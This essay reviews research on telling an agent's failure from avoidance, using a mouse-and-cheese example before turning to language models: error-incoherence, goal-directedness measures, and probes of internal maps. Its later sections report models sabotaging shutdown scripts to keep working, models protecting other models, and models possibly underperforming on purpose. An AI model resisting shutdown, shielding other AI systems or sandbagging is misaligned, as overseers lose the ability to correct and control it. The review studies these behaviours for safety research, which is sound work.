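Both mice adapt, so both are agents, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right is not. Kenton and colleagues propose a procedure that turns such results into a diagram of which variables are decisions and which variables the agent cares about. The diagram is the same for both mice, because it shows that the cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse likes it. An observer could work out from the table whether the mouse likes the cheese, but only by assuming that the mouse makes the best choice. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the procedure finds the right diagram also assumes this,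 since it requires every agent to maximise its expected utility after every change. A mouse with a crossed nose would not meet that requirement.

Their procedure can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it uses to get something else. Suppose the experimenter decides whether the cheese arrives, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that was going right only for the cheese will stop caring about the ice. Similarly, if a frightened mouse stops running to its hole when the hole no longer keeps the cat away, it was avoiding the cat and had no special liking for the hole.

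Failing to adapt doesn't show that an agent has no goal, because the agent may not know about the change or may be unable to learn. A thermostat will keep switching on a heater that someone has rewired to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat most trained programs the same way, because a program usually can't change its policy after training ends. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a version of their definition, also requires that the system can represent how its actions lead to outcomes.

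### Outcomes that give a reason to act

A related group of definitions identifies which results of a single action the agent was after. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends a result if it would not have acted had the action not affected that result. One of their examples is a case of wanting X and failing: a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because nothing else could save him, but the patient dies.

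Suppose the operation saves the patient 30% of the time, the doctor values survival at 1, and the effort of operating subtracts 0.1. Operating is then worth 0.2 and doing nothing is worth 0. Now suppose the patient would survive in exactly the same cases without an operation. Doing nothing would then be worth 0.3, so the doctor would not operate. The doctor was therefore operating to affect whether the patient lived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result is the best of those the agent thinks possible, which here is survival. A doctor who wanted the patient dead would not have operated.

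They hesitate to apply the word "intends" to long shots. They say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win, and that it would be strange to say she intends to. They may be right about the word, but hoping is enough for the present question, because the ticket-buyer wants to win and nearly always fails.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition and corrects it, because it allows an agent to intend things that it cannot influence. For example, a program that recommends videos could intend for a user to fall asleep with the app running, because it does best when that happens, even if nothing it recommends can bring this about. Under the paper's own definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good as the one it chose, were that other action also guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Suppose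 Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

These definitions require knowing the agent's utilities, which an observer is trying to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based on behaviour alone, in which the experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. One trained program collected the coin on normal levels, but when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had regularly been getting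 the coin without intending to. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin.

In the corridor, the experimenter could fix the outcome by putting cheese at both ends. The mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to prefer either direction, so it turns left with probability 0.5. So does the mouse that wants to avoid cheese, because it will find cheese either way. Removing the cheese altogether has the same effect on both mice. So with two outcomes, removing the reason to act shows that a mouse was responding to the cheese, but not whether it was seeking or avoiding it.

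Ward and colleagues' behavioural version uses the outcomes an agent brings about now to determine whether it seeks or avoids something. This works for competent agents, but it gives the wrong answer for a mouse whose crossed nose leads it away from the cheese every time. The mouse always ends up without cheese. If we guarantee that outcome by removing the cheese, the mouse has no smell to follow and wanders at random. Its behaviour has changed, so by this test it intended to go without cheese. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent is optimal under every change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. This mouse isn't optimal, so the proof doesn't cover it.

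They acknowledge that beliefs can cause trouble. In a story they take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, the mouse with the crossed nose doesn't know where its choices lead.

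### Adding ability

A more direct way to tell failure from avoidance is to make X easier and see whether it happens more often. An agent that has been trying and failing should succeed more often, while an agent that has been avoiding X should use any new ability to get better at avoiding it.

The patient with the full bottle of tablets is an easy case. Her doctor could set a reminder on her phone. If the bottle then starts to empty, she had probably been forgetting the tablets, but if she switches the reminder off, she probably doesn't want to take them.

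The experimenter could light the corridor so that the mouse can see the cheese, or use a cheese with a stronger smell. Suppose that sight is as reliable as an ordinary sense of smell, with β = log 2, and that a stronger smell raises β to log 4 for any mouse that can smell. The table gives the probability that the mouse moves towards the cheese.

| The mouse | Ordinary cheese in the dark | With the light on | Stronger cheese in the dark |
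|---|---|---|---|
| avoids the cheese | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| wants the cheese, smells it on the wrong side | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| does not care | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wants the cheese, cannot smell | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| avoids the cheese, cannot smell | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Turning on the light lets an observer tell apart mice that couldn't be told apart by watching alone. The observer who began with unequal priors ended up thinking avoidance four times as likely as a crossed nose. If the mouse moves towards the cheese in four of five runs with the light on, the odds shift by a factor of 4³, or 64, in favour of a crossed nose, making it 16 times as likely as avoidance. The observer can also use the light to tell apart the three mice at 0.5, which can't be done by comparing them with chance.

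The stronger cheese makes the mouse with the crossed nose wrong more reliably. Its rate of reaching the cheese falls from 0.2 to 0.06, exactly as it would for an avoider that had become better at avoiding. An aid has to repair or bypass the defect, so the experimenter needs some idea of what the defect might be, though not the full account of failure that inverse planning requires.

Giving the agent more time to think can work in the same way. The short-sighted mouse, with one token and two gates to pass, shut itself out by spending the token at the first gate. Given enough time to think both gates through, such a mouse will spend the token at the first gate less often if it wants the cheese and more often if it wants to avoid it.

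Removing an obstacle can make an outcome more frequent even for an agent that wants to avoid it. Suppose a glass panel has been keeping every mouse from the cheese. Taking it away raises the frequency of reaching the cheese from 0 to 0.8 for a mouse that wants the cheese, to 0.5 for one that doesn't care, and to 0.2 for one that wants to avoid it but sometimes makes mistakes. The right comparison is therefore with the mouse that doesn't care, just as the test for the controlled variable compares what happens with what would happen if nothing resisted.

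An experiment may also change what the agent wants. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it refused once it was told that the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have changed how much weight GPT-4 gave to being harmless. Similarly, reminding a patient to take her tablets could frighten her into taking them when she had decided not to.

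### What the negated pair still allows

None of these experiments overcomes the impossibility proof. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including with the light on, so an experiment gives a real observer only part of that knowledge. The negated pair also predicts every result. The mouse that went from 0.2 to 0.8 may want cheese and have a crossed nose, or it may hate cheese, avoid it competently in the dark, and choose the wrong direction whenever it can see.

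Most people would dismiss the second explanation, because it implies that seeing the cheese makes the mouse worse at getting what it wants. To dismiss it, we have to assume that ability serves the goal, meaning that an aid which the agent could ignore doesn't leave it worse off by its own reward function. Write π₀ for the agent's policy without the aid and π₁ for its policy with it. If the aid makes X more frequent, then for a reward function R that rewards only X,

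V_R(π₁) > V_R(π₀), and therefore V_−R(π₁) < V_−R(π₀).

If X becomes more frequent, only R passes. If X becomes less frequent, only −R passes. If nothing changes, both pass, and the experiment has not settled whether the agent wants X or wants to avoid it. The agent must be able to ignore the aid, which rules out removing the glass panel. A mouse that avoids cheese is worse off without the panel, but it can't choose to go on as if the panel were there. The mouse can shut its eyes to the light, though, and the agent with the book of digits can leave the book closed.

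This differs from assuming that the agent does better than chance. The mouse with the crossed nose does worse than chance in the dark, so that assumption gives the wrong sign for what the mouse wants, while its response to the light gives the right one. The experimenter also doesn't need to know how well a random policy would do, which helps when nobody can say what a random policy is, as in writing an essay.

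The assumption can still be false. The stronger cheese is an aid that the mouse with the crossed nose could ignore, but it leaves the mouse worse off. Temptation can make the assumption false for people too. If a shop starts delivering donuts to Alice's desk, she will eat more of them. An experimenter who takes this as proof that she wants donuts is ignoring everything she did to get to the vegetarian café. Beth, who takes the long way round to avoid the donut shop, would probably ask the shop to stop delivering.

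Trying several different aids reduces the risk, but an improvement is stronger evidence than a lack of one. An aid that takes a mouse from 0.2 to 0.8 is strong evidence that it wanted the cheese all along, while an aid that changes nothing may have missed the defect. Suppose an experimenter thinks failure and avoidance are equally likely and gives each aid an even chance of fixing any defect. Each aid that clearly makes no difference then halves the odds of failure, so after three such aids the probability that the mouse wants the cheese is still one in nine.

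## Wrong aim and lack of ability in language models

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It is much easier to experiment on than a mouse, because a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions, and start again with a copy that retains nothing from the earlier trials.

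When a language model fails at a task, it can be unclear whether it was trying to do what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug and the program still crashes. The model may have been unable to find the bug, or it may have misunderstood which bug the user meant. It may also have been aiming at something other than a working program, such as a short answer, because its training rewarded short answers. Greater ability would help in the first case and a clearer request in the second, but a model with a different aim might still fail with both.

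### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sort failures by how consistent they are. They reason that a model pursuing the wrong goal will keep producing the same unwanted result, while a model that is a "hot mess" will go wrong differently each time. To measure this, they use a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually work these out by training many models on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead take one finished model and ask it the same question repeatedly, varying the worked examples that come before the question and the random choices the model makes as it writes. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

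error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

where both sums run over all the questions. At 0, the model makes the same errors every time. At 1, its average answer is right and all the error comes from scatter.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2, and it is the same for any other wrong answer. If a model picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

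bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

The model is wrong 60% of the time, so its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Of this, 0.72 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6. The table compares it with other models.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 40% of the time, otherwise B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
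| A 40% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| guesses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| never A, but B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

(For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a version of the split that works with logarithms of probabilities. They report that the versions agree qualitatively.)

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. Developers have released considerably stronger models since. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they collected three answers using each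 of ten different sets of worked examples.

On all of these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

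That doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Perhaps when an attempt goes wrong, the model both writes more and produces an unpredictable result.

Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. Averaging eight answers from the model that picks A 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly would reduce its variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.16. But a model that acts in the world often can't average eight attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

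The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. As size increased, their errors became less incoherent on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

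Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. They expect these failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong aim.

### From consistent errors to a wrong aim

A model can make the same error every time without having a wrong aim. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer whenever someone asks, even if it is trying to be correct. Its error-incoherence on that question is 0, the lowest possible value.

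An agent with a wrong aim can also err inconsistently. The last model in the table might know that A is right and want to give any other answer. It carries out this aim perfectly, yet a third of its error is variance. With n options, the error-incoherence of such an avoider is

(n − 2) / (2(n − 1)),

while that of a guesser is always 1/2. With 100 options, the avoider's is 0.495, so the measure hardly distinguishes it from a guesser. The mouse that disliked one square in a room of 100 was hard to detect for the same reason. Consistency is a sign of an aim that only one result satisfies, and avoidance is usually not an aim of that kind.

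With only two options, the measure contains no information beyond the success rate. If we treat reaching the cheese as the right answer for a mouse that moves towards it with probability p, then

bias² = 2(1 − p)², variance = 2p(1 − p), and error-incoherence = p.

The mouse that avoids the cheese and the mouse with the crossed nose both score 0.2, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. The mouse that seeks the cheese competently scores 0.8. Its errors count as more incoherent than those of the other two only because it makes fewer of them.

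*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the main published criticism, also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, not because they preferred another point. The post criticizes the ratio too. By this definition, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent, while a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent, even though it almost never errs and might be very good at pursuing harmful goals.

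The post also disputes the claim about size, arguing that in most of the experiments, larger models were either about as incoherent as smaller ones or less so. In another model family, Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

The researchers accepted some of this criticism in the comments. They agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and the paper now says "error-incoherence". They also revised an accompanying blog post, and one of them apologised that parts of the original were sloppy. But the same researcher defended the paper itself, arguing that developers work to reduce a model's total error, while the study is about what the remaining errors look like, which is a separate question from how many there are. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about the ratio.

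The answer about ability is less satisfactory. The author replied that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in some way, that a lack of ability could be one cause of it, and that the critic perhaps meant "intention". This fits the paper's definitions, but if bias includes every consistent error whatever its cause, finding a lot of bias doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal. In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the author also wrote that a model which deceives its developers "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", since it will consistently achieve an outcome they don't want. That is right if the model has a single outcome to reach and the researchers are measuring that outcome, but it is less clear if the model only wants to prevent something.

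The post *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion. The post *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The split still helps rule out noise. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 isn't choosing at random, and asking it again won't help. To tell whether it has a wrong aim or a wrong belief, a researcher also has to know what it can do.

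### Measuring ability first

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), consistent failure may reflect a limit on what an agent can do, and not the absence of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use the resources and capabilities one has to achieve a given goal. This differs from MEG, which gives a mouse a higher score simply for having a better nose. Their formula is

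GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from random choices, and R_able is what the model would average if it made full use of its abilities.

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices produce towers that average 15 cm. A model that could average 18 cm but averages only 17 cm has a GD of 2/3. A weaker model that averages 16 cm, the most it can manage, has a GD of 1. A negative GD means the model does worse than chance, which Everitt and colleagues call anti-goal-directedness. A GD above 1 would mean they had underestimated the model's abilities.

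Their experiments use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model acts by writing commands, for example to measure a block or to stack it on another. The measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model can measure a block any number of times and average the results. In the simplest task, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

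To estimate R_able for this task, the researchers first ask the model only to measure the height of one block, and record its errors over many attempts. They then run 10,000 simulations of an agent that measures every block with errors of this size and stacks the two that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers estimates how tall the model's tower would be, on average, if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it does when asked only to measure.

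The other tasks involve dividing all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model is given the heights and only has to name the best arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, while the simulation replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines measuring, planning and building. For these tasks, the researchers also test separately how many arrangements the model can generate, how accurately it calculates their heights, whether it picks the best one, and how well it builds an arrangement chosen for it.

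Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now well behind the best, using 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 random seeds. None appeared to use its abilities fully when it had to gather information, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers couldn't be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built its tower without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be, and the tower was not the best one available.

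Goal-directedness (GD) depended on how well a model performed relative to its ability, not on performance alone. No model was perfect at planning and building the two towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high GD because they built about as well as they could. Two OpenAI models had lower GD because they did no better than the rest on this task, even though they were nearly perfect at building an arrangement that somebody else had chosen.

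Losing track of a long conversation doesn't fully explain why the models underperformed. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Encouragement also made some difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

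The mouse shows what a separate measure of ability adds. Suppose that all the mouse's mistakes come from its nose, and that we train it to press a lever on the side where it smells cheese in return for water. A mouse with a healthy nose presses the correct lever 80% of the time, and one with a crossed nose presses it 20% of the time. A mouse that went wherever it smelled cheese would therefore average a utility of 0.6 with a healthy nose and −0.6 with a crossed one, if cheese is worth +1 and its absence −1. Both the avoider and the seeker with the crossed nose actually average −0.6, and a random mouse averages 0. So

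GD is −0.6 / 0.6 = −1 for the avoider and −0.6 / −0.6 = 1 for the seeker with the crossed nose.

The measure gets both signs right, which comparison with chance alone couldn't do. It works only if the mouse wants the water and presses the lever for the side where it smells the cheese, so the normative assumption is now about the test of ability rather than the main task.

Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that a model needs less motivation for a small task than for a large one. They find this plausible but acknowledge that the larger task might motivate a model more. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or a failure to plan will look like a lack of effort. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood this, although for the two-tower tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. According to research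 cited in *The Law of Stop* (2026), language models can also underperform on purpose, in which case a test of ability would underestimate what they can do.

A low GD also does not explain why the model made too little effort. The model may not have the goal of building the towers, or it may have another goal that competes with it. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. The models mostly performed better than random but below what their abilities allowed, so they showed a lack of effort rather than avoidance.

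### Models that did not shut down

A dispute that began in 2025 concerns models that did something their users had apparently told them not to do. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. Some models then interfered with the shutdown script and carried on with the maths.

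*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. They might have wanted to keep running for its own sake, or to finish the maths, which they couldn't do once they were off. Or they might have been unsure which of their instructions took priority.

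Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment meant to separate these explanations, run mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers varied the user's message and, in one version, the timing of the shutdown. Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the user's message said about shutdown | When the shutdown came | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
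| nothing | during the maths | 7% |
| a shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | during the maths | 84% |
| complying comes before every other instruction, and the way to comply is to keep using the command | during the maths | 100% |
| the same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | during the maths | 100% |
| no instruction about which task comes first | after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

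The researchers also tried the clearer instructions on o3 and o4-mini and saw no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. Both models always complied when the shutdown came after the maths.

The 7% looks worse than it is, because Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately used the command again. A model that first tried to save its work or looked at what the shutdown script did counted as non-compliant, even if it would have gone on to shut down. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

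Some of the failures also seem to have been attempts to comply. Gemini sometimes issued no command because it took this to be the way to accept the shutdown, so it was closer to the clumsy adult who drops the toy than to the one who won't hand it over. The clearer message both corrected this misunderstanding and settled which instruction came first, so the rise from 84% to 100% doesn't show how much each change contributed.

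Palisade's own rewordings worked less well. Thorstad reports that telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should allow it even if it interfered with their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and also found it less effective. The team takes this as a further sign that the behaviour depends on how the user phrases the request.

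The runs in which the shutdown came after the maths are perhaps the best evidence that Gemini resisted shutdown in order to finish the maths. In those runs, resisting no longer helped it finish, and it stopped resisting. If it had strongly wanted to keep running for its own sake, it should have gone on resisting. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning also concerned finishing the task or saving its work.

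These results don't show that the models had no wish to continue. Suppose a model gives a value of s to staying on for its own sake, m to finishing the maths, and o to obeying an instruction to shut down. It resists when

s + m > o.

Clearer instructions raise o and probably lower m, since they tell the model not to worry about the maths. Waiting until the maths is finished reduces m to 0. In both cases the model's compliance shows that s is smaller than o, but s could still be large if the model's preference for obedience is strong. To measure s, an experimenter would have to let the model choose between stopping and continuing when it has no task to finish and no instruction to follow. Google DeepMind accepts that the results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation.

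The number of runs also limits what a test can show. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000, so finding no resistance doesn't prove that a model never resists.

Another of Palisade's results fits less well with the idea that the instructions were unclear. *The Law of Stop* emphasises that most models resisted shutdown more when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions that are supposed to outrank anything the user types, so the move should have made the instruction's priority clearer. The models may have given more weight to the user's message, which set the maths, than to the intended ranking. In that case, the instructions were clear enough to a person who knew the ranking, but the models weren't following it.

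In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that there is no need to assume the models love survival. An agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of goals. On this view, the models recognised the advantage of staying on and gave it up only because an explicit instruction took priority. Users can't write such an instruction for every undesirable means that might help a model.

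A member of the team replied that a model may resist a particular shutdown because it would interrupt a task, or its training may have left it with a general tendency to preserve itself. Resistance to particular interruptions can fully explain the experiment, so the team member no longer counted it as evidence of the general tendency. The reader answered that this reasoning about particular tasks was itself the cause for concern, because it applies to so many tasks.

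By this point, they largely agree about why the models resisted but disagree about what to expect next. If the problem is mostly unclear instructions, better instructions should prevent much of the resistance. If models increasingly infer that staying on helps with whatever they are doing, each better instruction will fix only the case it was written for. The experiments with maths problems can't show which view is right, because they involve only one task and one kind of interference.

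Thorstad also urges caution about drawing large conclusions from the study, because the models weren't doing anything harmful and it was a single study of a single task. He adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the rates measured after Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted most of the time, and users can't be relied on to include one.

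Fortune (2026) reports that in a later University of California study, models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. A model's wish to keep itself running doesn't explain why it would protect another. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents or something like solidarity with other AI systems. An experiment could test these explanations by putting a person, an AI system and an ordinary program at risk in otherwise identical scenarios. Models acting out of solidarity should protect the AI system more than the person, while models averse to harming agents should protect both and do little for the program. A model that had learned to protect others by imitating people might behave the same way as the averse models,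 so the test would not distinguish imitation from aversion.

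## Evidence from the agent's workings and its history

Researchers can trace the nerves of a mouse or print out every number in a language model. If a mouse wants cheese, presumably something in its brain makes this true, so an observer who looked inside might be able to tell whether it wants cheese or wants to avoid it, without guessing from its behaviour.

### The same wires under two descriptions

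A commenter on LessWrong, replying to Armstrong, doubted that an agent's goal could be read from its workings. In the commenter's example, one chess program gives high scores to winning positions and looks for the highest score. A second program reverses the scores and looks for the lowest, so it plays the same moves. Examining the computer while it runs might still distinguish the two programs, so the commenter changed the computer in the example as well.

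Computers usually store the sign of such a score as a single bit, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative. Suppose somebody builds a machine that uses the opposite convention and runs the reversed program on it.

| | Original program, ordinary machine | Reversed program, reversed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a win | +1 | −1 |
| Sign bit stored for a win | 0 | 0 |
| Score for a loss | −1 | +1 |
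| Sign bit stored for a loss | 1 | 1 |
| What the program looks for | the highest score | the lowest score |
| Sign bit of a winning move that it picks | 0 | 0 |

The same circuit finds the lowest number on the reversed machine and the highest number on the ordinary machine, so the same wires carry the same voltages at every moment of the game. An engineer with perfect instruments would find no difference between the two machines, because only their manuals differ.

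The commenter concluded that reward functions exist only in our descriptions of agents. Armstrong largely agreed, since he thinks that to say an agent has a reward function is to interpret it. This seems right about the sign of a number inside a machine. The two chess programs are one mechanism described in two ways, so looking inside can't distinguish them. But a mouse that avoids cheese and a mouse with a crossed nose can have different mechanisms, so looking inside may help there. The impossibility result applies equally to the chess programs and the mice because it depends only on the policy.

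The commenter also suggested, but called the idea sketchy, that feelings might determine whether an agent wants X or wants to avoid it. Misery may be bad in itself, rather than because we avoid it. Given a map of a mountain, a program can find the way down as easily as it can find the way up on the same map with the heights reversed. But on a real mountain, a ball rolls down by itself and needs a motor to go up. Good and bad feelings might differ physically in a similar way, in which case a mouse's feelings on finding cheese would show whether it wanted the cheese.

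Armstrong replied that we are trying to work out what is bad from what creatures avoid. A creature might avoid misery by accident while trying to avoid its opposite. A brain scan wouldn't remove this difficulty, because somebody would first have to decide which brain activity was misery, and would probably decide that by looking at what people avoid or complain about.

### Which part is the goal

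In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers only the agent's policy. White-box knowledge adds the agent's internal parts and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the parts mean, for example that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions. The parts don't come with these labels, so an observer has to make assumptions to label them. One reader compared white-box knowledge to having a program's source code with all the names replaced by random strings. The reader also asked what we should do if none of the parts corresponds to preferences.

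Suppose we open up a mouse and find a single nerve running from its nose to its legs. When the cheese is on the left, the nerve makes the mouse go right. If we count this reversal as part of the nose, the mouse wants the cheese but smells it on the wrong side. If we count it as part of the goal, the mouse is avoiding the cheese. Both descriptions fit the nerve, much as both signs fit the chess program, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

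A slightly more complicated mouse has an internal map. Its nose and eyes both mark the position of the cheese on the map, and its legs respond to the map. If the connection between the nose and the map is reversed, only smell is affected, so the mouse will find the cheese when the light is on. A reversal between the map and the legs affects its response to both senses, so the mouse will move away from the cheese even in the light. A crossed nose and avoidance are therefore really different in this kind of mouse, and we could find the difference by tracing the nerves without turning on the light.

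We would still be assuming that the middle part is a map of where the cheese is, and that the part after it pursues or avoids what the map shows. Anyone who blamed clumsy legs that always go the wrong way would have to explain why the legs go the right way for everything else, if they do.

### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a search for such a map in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to move one step at a time towards a goal square on grids 7 to 15 squares across, ranging from open floors to mazes. It could always see the whole grid as text. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, and on the largest, 79%. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

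To find out what the model believed about the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicted what was on each square from the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it. They recorded these activations just before the model began its written reasoning. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Its most likely positions for the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average, but its predictions about walls were imprecise. A simpler, linear probe got 39% right on grids where the main probe got 76%.

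The researchers then judged each move on both the real grid and the map they had decoded from the model. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. If the model's map puts the goal on its left and the model goes left, it is pursuing the goal even if the goal is really on its right. On this view, many of its failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

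Judging moves by the agent's own beliefs is a better way to count failures, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if the decoded map were unrelated to the model's choices, a wrong move would be right on the map a quarter of the time when one of the four moves is best, and half the time when two are. In the most maze-like grids, only 37% of wrong moves were right on the map.

Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map, with 87% right on the real grid and 82.5% right on the map. Out of 100 moves, about 13 were wrong on the real grid, and roughly 8 of these were right on the map. But roughly 13 other moves were right on the real grid and wrong on the map. The researchers think this may be because they chose one square each for the model and the goal when the probe was unsure about both. When they allowed several candidate squares, more moves counted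 as right than on the real grid, but extra candidates make it easier for any move to count.

Finding a map doesn't show that the model uses it, so the researchers replaced some of the activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activations in a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect.

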